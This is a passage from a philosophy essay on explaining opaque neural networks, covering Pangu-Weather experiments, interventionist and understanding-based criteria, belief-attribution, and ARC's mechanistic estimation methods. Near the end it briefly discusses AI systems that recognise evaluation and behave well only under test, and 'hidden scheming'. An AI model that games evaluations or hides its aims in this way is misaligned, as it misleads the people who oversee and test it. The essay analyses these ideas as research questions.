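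Finally, they consider two networks that match the phenomenon on every possible input. The first goes through the same internal steps as the phenomenon, while the second goes through different ones. We could explain both networks faithfully, but only the explanation of the first would also describe the phenomenon. A scientist who had that network would believe something true about the world, but only by luck. The Clock and the Pizza are a real example of two networks that give the same answers by different methods.

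The argument succeeds against anyone who treats reliability and faithfulness as proof. But it may not reveal a special weakness of networks, since no amount of data about outcomes singles out one theory. Physicists accept the Navier–Stokes equations partly because the equations follow from more general laws and work for many other fluids. Oh and Jin can agree, because they say the missing premise must come from independent theory, from systems whose structure we know, or from experiments on the phenomenon itself. Without such support, they don't think the explanation of a network even counts as a serious hypothesis about the world. That seems too strict, because a surprising pattern in a reliable network may be worth testing before anyone has a theory of it.

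We have plenty of theory about the weather that does not depend on neural networks. We can use it to check a network's predictions for situations that never occurred, even if we cannot identify any premises in its weights.

### Heating the tropics inside a network

We can use a network to explore the "what if" questions of the interventionist account by changing its input and running it again. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a global weather-forecasting network. They chose four classical experiments in atmospheric physics that do not resemble the network's training data.

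In the first, they added a steady source of heat in the tropics. Decades earlier, Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill had used greatly simplified equations to work out what should happen. Near the surface, air should flow along the equator towards the heated region, and a pair of low-pressure circulations should form to its west, one on each side of the equator. Pangu-Weather produced this pattern near the heating. It also produced planetary waves, bends in the winds thousands of kilometres long, which spread out of the tropics as they do in the real atmosphere.

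In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam added a small local disturbance to the average winter jet stream over the North Pacific. From this starting state, the network produced realistic storms and fronts. It also produced polar lows, which are small, intense storms over cold seas, although no one had put them in. Other local disturbances grew into realistic hurricanes.

The remaining experiment tested the balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along the lines of equal pressure, because the Earth's rotation deflects the air until the deflection balances the push of the pressure. Meteorologists often measure pressure by the height at which it falls to 500 hectopascals, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass. The balanced wind speed is

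*v* = (*g*/*f*) × *s*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *s* is the slope of the 500-hectopascal surface, and *f* depends on latitude. At 45 degrees, *f* is about 0.0001 per second, so a drop of 100 metres over 1,000 km goes with a wind of about 9.5 metres per second. Hakim and Masanam changed only the height and left the air at rest, which is badly out of balance. The network brought wind and pressure into balance in about six hours.

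These results make it unlikely that Pangu-Weather just looks up similar days in its training data. They also count somewhat against Duede's suggestion that networks can't be minimal models (idealised models like the lattice gas) because they fail outside the range of their training data. Beisbart allows that if a network succeeded over an extremely broad range of cases, we might infer that it tracks the relevant laws or causes, but he thinks the range of present networks is too narrow. The four unfamiliar experiments widen that range, although they all concern the Earth's atmosphere.

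The balance experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because wind and pressure are nearly always close to balance in the training data. A network could therefore pass by pulling any odd input towards something typical. Varying the width of the disturbance would help to rule this out. In theory, the wind mostly adjusts to the pressure when the disturbance is very wide, and the pressure mostly adjusts to the wind when the disturbance is narrow. There is no particular reason to expect a network that only makes its input more typical to get both cases right.

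The heating experiment is better evidence, because the heat source keeps pushing the atmosphere away from its usual state. But the training data also contain patches of heavy tropical rain, which heat the air around them, so the network may have learned the response from those. That need not count against it, because someone who learns from many examples how winds respond to heating has learned a real dependence, even if they can't state Gill's equations.

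### What right and wrong answers are worth

If we trust a network's forecasts when we change its input, we can use them to explain single events. Suppose a network forecasts a storm over Bern, but forecasts clear skies when we remove a low over France from the input. We can then say that the storm came because of the low, which anyone can understand. We don't need to know how the network arrived at either forecast, as long as both are right.

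Knüsel and Baumberger used a similar method on global warming, with a machine-learning model that was not a neural network. As Beisbart describes it, the model reproduced the observed rise in temperature when they included the human influence on the Earth's energy balance, but not when they left it out. Beisbart accepts that this can identify a partial cause if the model is right about how the temperature depends on the input, and if changing the input does not stand in for a change in another cause that the model omits. The low over France, for example, comes with moist air. If humidity is not among the inputs, an effect of the moisture may look like an effect of the low. We need to know a good deal about the explanation already to know that nothing important is missing.

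Correct answers about familiar storms also don't guarantee correct answers about stronger ones. We can test this by removing the most intense hurricanes from the training data and then giving the network the early stages of one. Suppose the lowest central pressure in the remaining data is 950 hectopascals, and the real storm falls to 900. A network that stops near 950 has learned how weaker storms develop, but not a rule that holds at any strength. Its answer to "what if the sea had been two degrees warmer?" might be right for an ordinary storm and badly wrong for a record one. We should remove such storms from every ocean, or the network could apply to the Atlantic what it learned in the Pacific.

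A wrong forecast is harder to learn from when it comes from a neural network. If a conventional program makes a hurricane too weak, meteorologists can suspect the size of the grid boxes or the formula for clouds, change that one item and run the program again. They may find that a single premise was wrong. With a network, researchers can add training data or change the design, but either change may alter weights throughout the network, so they can't tell which assumption about hurricanes was false. A correct forecast likewise supports the network as a whole, at least for similar inputs, but not any particular claim about why hurricanes strengthen.

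In the heating experiment, the network shows that a pair of lows forms west of the heating. Gill's theory also explains why they form there, by deriving them from the Earth's rotation and the way waves travel near the equator. If a network showed a response that no theory predicts, meteorologists could try to reproduce it in a physical model, and then switch off the rotation or the moisture separately to see which of them the response depends on.

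## Which criteria of explanation opaque networks can meet

We can learn what happens when the tropics get hotter from either Gill's theory or Pangu-Weather, but only the theory has premises that a person can read. Some accounts of explanation treat this difference as decisive and others hardly count it, so whether an opaque network can be explained depends partly on the criterion. The main criteria are truth, deducibility, lawlike generality, few premises, identifiable parts, correct answers to "what if" questions, and success in use.

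### What an explanation has to contain

Truth is the easiest criterion to meet. It requires separate statements, but the things they describe need not make separate contributions to the network's output. Anyone with the mammogram network's file can make millions of true statements about its weights. But truth alone isn't enough to explain the network's output for a given image, because some of those weights don't affect that output.

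Deducibility is nearly as easy to meet. It requires separate premises, and the weights, the pixels and the rule that applies to every unit can serve as these premises, however large the network is.

Lawlike generality requires a general premise. The weights are particular facts, and the rule for the units is general but mathematical, so an opaque network meets this criterion only in part. Páez also points out that a trained network as a whole is more like a law than an event, because it gives an output for every possible input. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they could not say how to explain laws, and Páez thinks the situation is no better today.

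The demands for few premises and for identifiable parts both require items that can be told apart, and the results are mixed. Five frequencies account for most of what the addition network does, but nobody has found a comparably short explanation of a Go program. Researchers could identify GPT-2's name movers as causes, but many dictionary entries depend on the random values from which training starts. A network can meet both demands without anyone knowing it yet, and it stops being opaque to people once they have found and learned the explanation.

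### What would have happened otherwise

The interventionist criterion requires us only to name the thing we would change. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks deep networks fail even this test. His example is the attention layer, which gives each word of the input a weight. Many researchers took these weights to show which words mattered. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied a network that scores how positive film reviews are. Its attention layer might give the most weight to a word like "waste", but they found other weights that favored a word like "was" and produced the same score. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith deleted many of the highest weights, also without changing the output.

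Grimsley agrees that attention weights don't explain the output, but he doubts that interventions can show what does explain it. A proper intervention changes one factor and holds the other relevant factors fixed. He argues that this is impossible in a deep network because nobody can separate the value of one unit from the values of all the others.

That isn't true of software, though it may be true of a society. Researchers can set one activation to any value and freeze the rest, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the name movers. The hard part is knowing what to freeze. Grimsley also says that, by definition, nobody can establish a pattern of dependence in a black box. But then we can't know that a particular network is a black box until we have looked for such a pattern. The film-review tests support the criterion. They showed that the score would have been the same, which correctly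 answered a "what if" question and refuted a plausible but bad explanation.

The more serious worry is that correct answers are too easy to get, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it on another input to see what it would do.

### Understanding as an ability

According to Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, a person understands something when they can say what would have happened if things had been different, what would follow from a change, and how to bring about a desired result. De Regt also treats understanding as a skill. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming can answer an exam question, but she doesn't understand the warming until she can connect cause and effect through something like the greenhouse effect. Neither view limits the number of items in an explanation. Ylikoski adds that we should judge understanding by what people can do,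 without guessing at what is in their heads.

Páez bases his proposal for machine learning on these views. He would ask whether people understand networks instead of whether networks have explanations. Signs of understanding include being able to predict a system, repair it, profit from it or game it. He sets no single standard, because a patient and a programmer need different abilities. Standards also change over time. Most seventeenth-century natural philosophers thought bodies could intelligibly affect each other only through contact, but after Newton's success, later ones accepted gravity acting at a distance. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski still require the answers to be true, whereas Páez allows understanding to rest on something not strictly true.

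This criterion can be tested, and some popular methods do badly on it. Páez describes an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from a computer system. Some participants also learned how the advice would have changed in a different situation. They were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting the system's advice in new situations, than people who had received no explanation. Participants who saw rules did better at identifying the factor but not at predicting new advice. In another study, maps of the important pixels helped people very little to predict how a network would classify new images. Researchers often don't check for such effects. One survey found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated "what if" explanations.

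Páez objects that these explanations show how to change an output but not why it changes. Suppose the bank tells Lucie that she would have got her mortgage if she had earned £5,000 more, with everything else the same. She finds a better-paid job, but her short time with the new employer lowers her score and the bank refuses her again. The bank's statement was true, but changing jobs altered her employment history as well as her income. To use the statement, Lucie needs to know how the inputs depend on one another and roughly how the network treats people like her. Buijsman similarly thinks that a single "what if" answer helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation.

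The main objection is that a person can get this ability by running the network. If that counts, everyone who has a copy understands the network. If the person has to answer unaided, she needs something compact enough to remember, so the explanation must again consist of a few meaningful items.

I think the objection is right that human limits return, but what a person remembers doesn't have to be a list of premises. Páez cites Linda Zagzebski's point that we can grasp how things are related through maps, diagrams and three-dimensional models. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero acquired part of their skill from examples, without any statement that described it.

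Someone may be able to predict a network's output without being able to explain it. One player might predict that AlphaZero will retreat its queen because she has noticed that it often does so in such positions. Another might also see what would go wrong if the rook captured on h5, and which change to the position would make the capture right, so she can explain the move as well as predict it.

The table gives a verdict on each criterion. It concerns explanations of the network itself, not of anything the network predicts.

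| Criterion | Needs separate items? | Can an opaque network meet it? | Supporting case | Explains a single output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Separate statements | Yes, if the weights are open | Mammogram network | Not by itself |
| Deducibility | Separate premises, but no shares of credit | Yes, at great length | Mammogram network | In form, though nobody can follow it |
| Lawlike generality | A general premise | In part | The rule that every unit obeys | Only with particular facts added |
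| Few premises | Yes | Sometimes | Addition network, but not Go | Yes, where someone has found them |
| Identifiable parts | Yes | Sometimes | Name movers; unstable dictionary entries | Yes, given a choice of parts |
| Correct "what if" answers | Only the thing changed | Yes | Name movers; film reviews | Yes, if the output depended on that thing |
| Success in use | No | To a degree | Grandmasters and AlphaZero | Sometimes; it may only predict it |

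### Stand-ins that are "true enough"

Since few people can learn to predict a network by studying its weights, Páez recommends giving them a simpler model whose output *M*(*x*) is usually close to the network's output *f*(*x*). The model might be a short list of rules, or a decision tree in which a user can follow another branch to see what would have happened with a different input. Páez borrows Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such models, and Angela Potochnik's idea that a representation can succeed by resembling its target in the functions that interest us. Physicists treat gas molecules as points for similar reasons.

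Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objected in 2019 that such explanations "must be wrong". She argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. The claim that they would be equal is too strong, because a description can give the same outputs as a network while using far fewer operations. But her second point is a real challenge, because if a simple model performs as well as the network, it is unclear why anyone should keep the network.

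One of Páez's own examples supports Rudin's recommendation to replace opaque models. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) produced short lists of rules for estimating the risk of a stroke. The lists were about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use, and did not perform substantially worse than some more complicated methods. They were learned from the same data as those methods, not from a network's outputs, so they are replacements for an opaque model rather than stand-ins for one. A stand-in is more useful where no simple model performs nearly as well as the network, as in Go, but there it will be wrong in some cases.

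A stand-in can explain a particular output even if it is wrong about others. Suppose that, according to a decision tree, the skin-cancer network returned 0.93 because the mole has a ragged border. We can smooth the border in the photograph and run the network again. If the score falls sharply, this output did depend on the border, even if the tree is wrong about other moles. If the score stays at 0.93, the tree predicted the output without explaining it. We can't distinguish the two cases by how often the tree agrees with the network overall, say 95% of the time.

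Physicists know roughly when treating molecules as points will mislead them, for instance at high pressure. Users of a stand-in model usually lack this knowledge and must test the model case by case. Páez says that a stand-in model should also be "causal enough" for its users, with more detail for scientists than for laypeople, but he leaves open what form such models should take.

### Beliefs and goals without separate parts

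In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends simplified explanations that describe a system as if it had beliefs and goals. He starts from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Predicting a chess computer's moves from its circuits or code would take enormous effort. If we assume it knows the rules and wants to win, we can narrow 20 or 30 legal moves to about four likely ones.

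Zerilli requires only that talk of beliefs helps us predict a network, so he doesn't need to find beliefs among its weights, where Ramsey and colleagues looked for them. In his example, a network rates the risk that prisoners will offend again. It has "beliefs" about each prisoner and general ones from its training, such as that an offender is high-risk if he is over 21 and his offence rates above 8 on a scale of 10. If that were its only general belief, we could predict that it would rate an 18-year-old whose offence rates 7 as low-risk. The network need not have separate parts that match the few separate, meaningful items in the explanation.

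Zerilli asks how someone can judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that an explanation is often good enough for this if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour about as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. We can judge a council's ban on tall buildings by the two or three considerations that moved most of the councillors, without knowing what happened in their brains. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) found that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow means wolf" is enough for us to reject that reason. Zerilli replies to Rudin that such explanations can mislead, but not because they are idealised.

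Zerilli accepts that prediction isn't enough, since we could simulate an agent perfectly without learning why it acts. He thinks brevity and the form of a reason supply what prediction lacks, but one of his own cases shows they may not. Suppose a network receives a prisoner's age and criminal record but not his race, and an explanation of its scores cites race because race correlates with those inputs. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores.

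In a simple version, the network rates prisoners as high-risk exactly when their records are long. Of 1,000 prisoners, 500 belong to group A and 500 to group B, and 450 prisoners in A and 50 in B have long records. The statement "It believes that members of A are dangerous" is brief, has the form of a reason, and correctly predicts the scores of 450 prisoners in each group, or 90% of the total. But changing a prisoner's group without changing his record would never change his score. The statement could alert a lawyer to a disparity worth investigating, but it doesn't explain any of the scores, including the 900 it predicts.

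A third condition would solve this problem. Changing the cited item must change the output as the explanation implies. The explanation about snow meets this condition if removing the snow from the picture changes the network's output from "wolf" to "husky".

The same condition helps with what Grimsley calls rationalisations. Harrison and colleagues (2017) had one network play the video game Frogger. They trained a second on the reasons human players gave for their moves, and used it to comment on the first. The comments sounded natural but didn't describe how the first network had chosen its moves. Grimsley objects that they give only a way a move might have come about, and that there are now two networks to explain. Attributing beliefs to a network can go wrong in the same way unless someone tests the attribution against how the network behaves when changes are made.

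Zerilli also assumes that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for the networks he was writing about, which learn from labelled examples, but much less safe for recent language models. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that AI systems already recognise when people are evaluating them. A system whose overriding goal was to be widely used would behave well in every test. An account of its goals fitted to those tests would predict more good behaviour, and might be wrong when accuracy mattered most.

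In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) doubts more broadly that artificial systems lend themselves to explanation by beliefs and desires the way people do. Zerilli himself lists cases that need a deeper explanation, such as malfunctions. He also discusses counterintuitive correlations. For example, a system may find that patients with asthma recover well from pneumonia, which is fairly easy to explain because hospitals probably treat these patients more aggressively. But where existing knowledge suggests no such reason, someone who knows the system's "belief" still can't tell whether a decision based on it was justified.

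### The training recipe

We could also explain a network by how it was made, citing its design, its objective (what training rewards), the learning rule and the data. For example, in the pictures used to train a network to tell wolves from huskies, wolves mostly had snow behind them and huskies didn't. Training strengthens whatever reduces the error, so the network came to rely on snow. This explanation consists of separate items that anyone can understand, and it doesn't cite any of the network's weights.

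Nguyen surveys theories of training. The best-known regularities are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss after training to the computing power, the amount of data or the number of weights. They are power laws, so each tenfold increase in computing power, for example, reduces part of the loss by the same proportion. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times the computing power would reduce that part by 11%, and a hundred times by 21%. Nguyen says that these laws hold over many orders of magnitude, although researchers still revise their exact form. Their range makes them much better candidates for laws than a list of weights. But they mainly predict, and they need explaining themselves. Theories of extremely wide networks go somewhat further. They simplify the mathematics of training and have predicted how the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, changes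 as networks grow.

Learning theory tries to explain why a network that does well on its training examples also does well on new ones. One of the simplest results of this kind says that the gap between the two error rates is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no larger than

√[(ln *H* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*]

where *H* is the number of different networks that training could have produced and *m* is the number of examples. Four times as many examples halve this limit. Nguyen points out that such results help explain why more data usually improves a network, even though the limits are loose.

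For large networks, the formula's limit is too loose to be useful. If each of the mammogram network's 11.2 million weights takes 32 bits, ln *H* is about 248 million. With 41,479 training images, the formula limits the gap to about 55, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.05 would take about 50 billion mammograms. Tighter results exist. The simple formula also suggests that networks with more weights should do worse on new examples, but in practice they often do better. According to Nguyen, researchers have made progress on this puzzle but not yet enough to give practical guidance in realistic settings.

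He also raises the strongest objection to explaining a behaviour by the recipe. It is often unclear whether the behaviour comes from the data, the learning rule, the layers or some combination, and several explanations may fit equally well after the fact. Retraining can help to tell them apart. If researchers added pictures of huskies in snow and the new network did not rely on the background, the original data would be the likely cause. Retraining the largest models this way would usually cost far too much.

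Even a correct recipe explains a tendency more easily than a single output. Natural selection explains why polar bears are white, but not why one bear caught a particular seal. Two networks with the same recipe but different random starting weights may disagree about a picture of a husky in slush, and the shared recipe can't explain why. To explain one output, we have to add that this picture contains snow and that this network responded to it.

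### Explanations for machines to read

ARC, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, which describes ARC's work in 2025, an explanation of a network is a formal text that may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm uses this text to estimate how the network behaves, such as how often it would cause a disaster.

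The usual way to estimate this is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the results. ARC instead wants estimates that follow from the network's structure. Suppose an algorithm has checked 100 of the network's 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network output 1 on all of them. The algorithm otherwise has only a crude argument that the average output is 0. ARC says that it should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural information connecting those inputs with the rest. Sampling would give 1, which amounts to inferring that the pattern has a reason without learning anything about that reason.

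ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. An explanation could meet this criterion just by containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work on average over questions chosen at random from a whole range.

ARC's *AlgZoo* analyzes a network with only ten weights whose task is to identify the smaller of two random numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. In an ideal version that ARC built by hand, the first number gets the score *x*₁ − *x*₀ and the second gets *x*₀ − *x*₁. For 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

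The trained network multiplies the two numbers by slightly different amounts before comparing them. Where this matters, the multipliers differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost equal. If we plot *x*₀ against *x*₁, the errors fill two thin wedges along the diagonal, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. All directions on the plot are equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

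(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

ARC also measures how much an explanation assumes. Checking which of two possibilities holds counts as one bit of "surprise", and checking that two multipliers agree to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. This explanation needs 18 checks of the first kind and two of the second, for a total of 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights, and it thinks it plausible that this network qualifies. This standard replaces the demand for few premises with one that doesn't depend on human memory.

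The method has made little progress on trained networks so far. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC worked out what five of that network's 16 units do, but most of the others have too many strong connections for it to do the same.

In 2026 ARC had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm for networks of ordinary layers with random weights. It estimates how activations are distributed at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. To do this, it alternates exact calculations with simplifications that keep the description from growing too fast. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for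 expectations of random products* applies the same alternating pattern to other problems. ARC has since launched a contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

Training creates patterns that this algorithm ignores. ARC hopes to build up an explanation during training, updating it each time the weights change. *Low probability estimation* reports earlier experiments with small trained language models, in which estimates that used the models' internal workings did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated sampling. *Returning to ARC* admits that nobody can predict from the workings of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, how often it will solve simple mathematical problems. It considers it very likely that all such behaviour has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the model. It puts the chance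 that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

Another difficulty, raised in a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that the search would have to explain hidden scheming, which may not affect training performance, without wasting effort on countless other things that don't affect it either. A later comment says ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026.

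If all this worked, Hempel could say that it explained the network, since he didn't require anyone to understand the premises. De Regt and Páez could at most say that people had a reliable tool. ARC's defence is that the estimate follows from the reason for the behaviour, so it may hold up in situations that nobody has sampled, which is a real advantage over counting outputs. But a person who trusts the algorithm is in much the same position as ARC's sampler, because she has good evidence that there is a reason but doesn't know what it is.

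ARC's estimates are also about averages. One exact input needs no estimate, because running the network gives the output. But ARC's definition lets us fix part of an input and average over the rest. If the method ever worked for a trained image classifier, we could fix some of a mammogram's pixels, vary the others at random, and estimate how often the network would still output "dense". An estimate of 99% would mean that the fixed pixels were nearly sufficient for this output. The radiologist would need to look only at those pixels, and a computer could handle the explanation behind the estimate.
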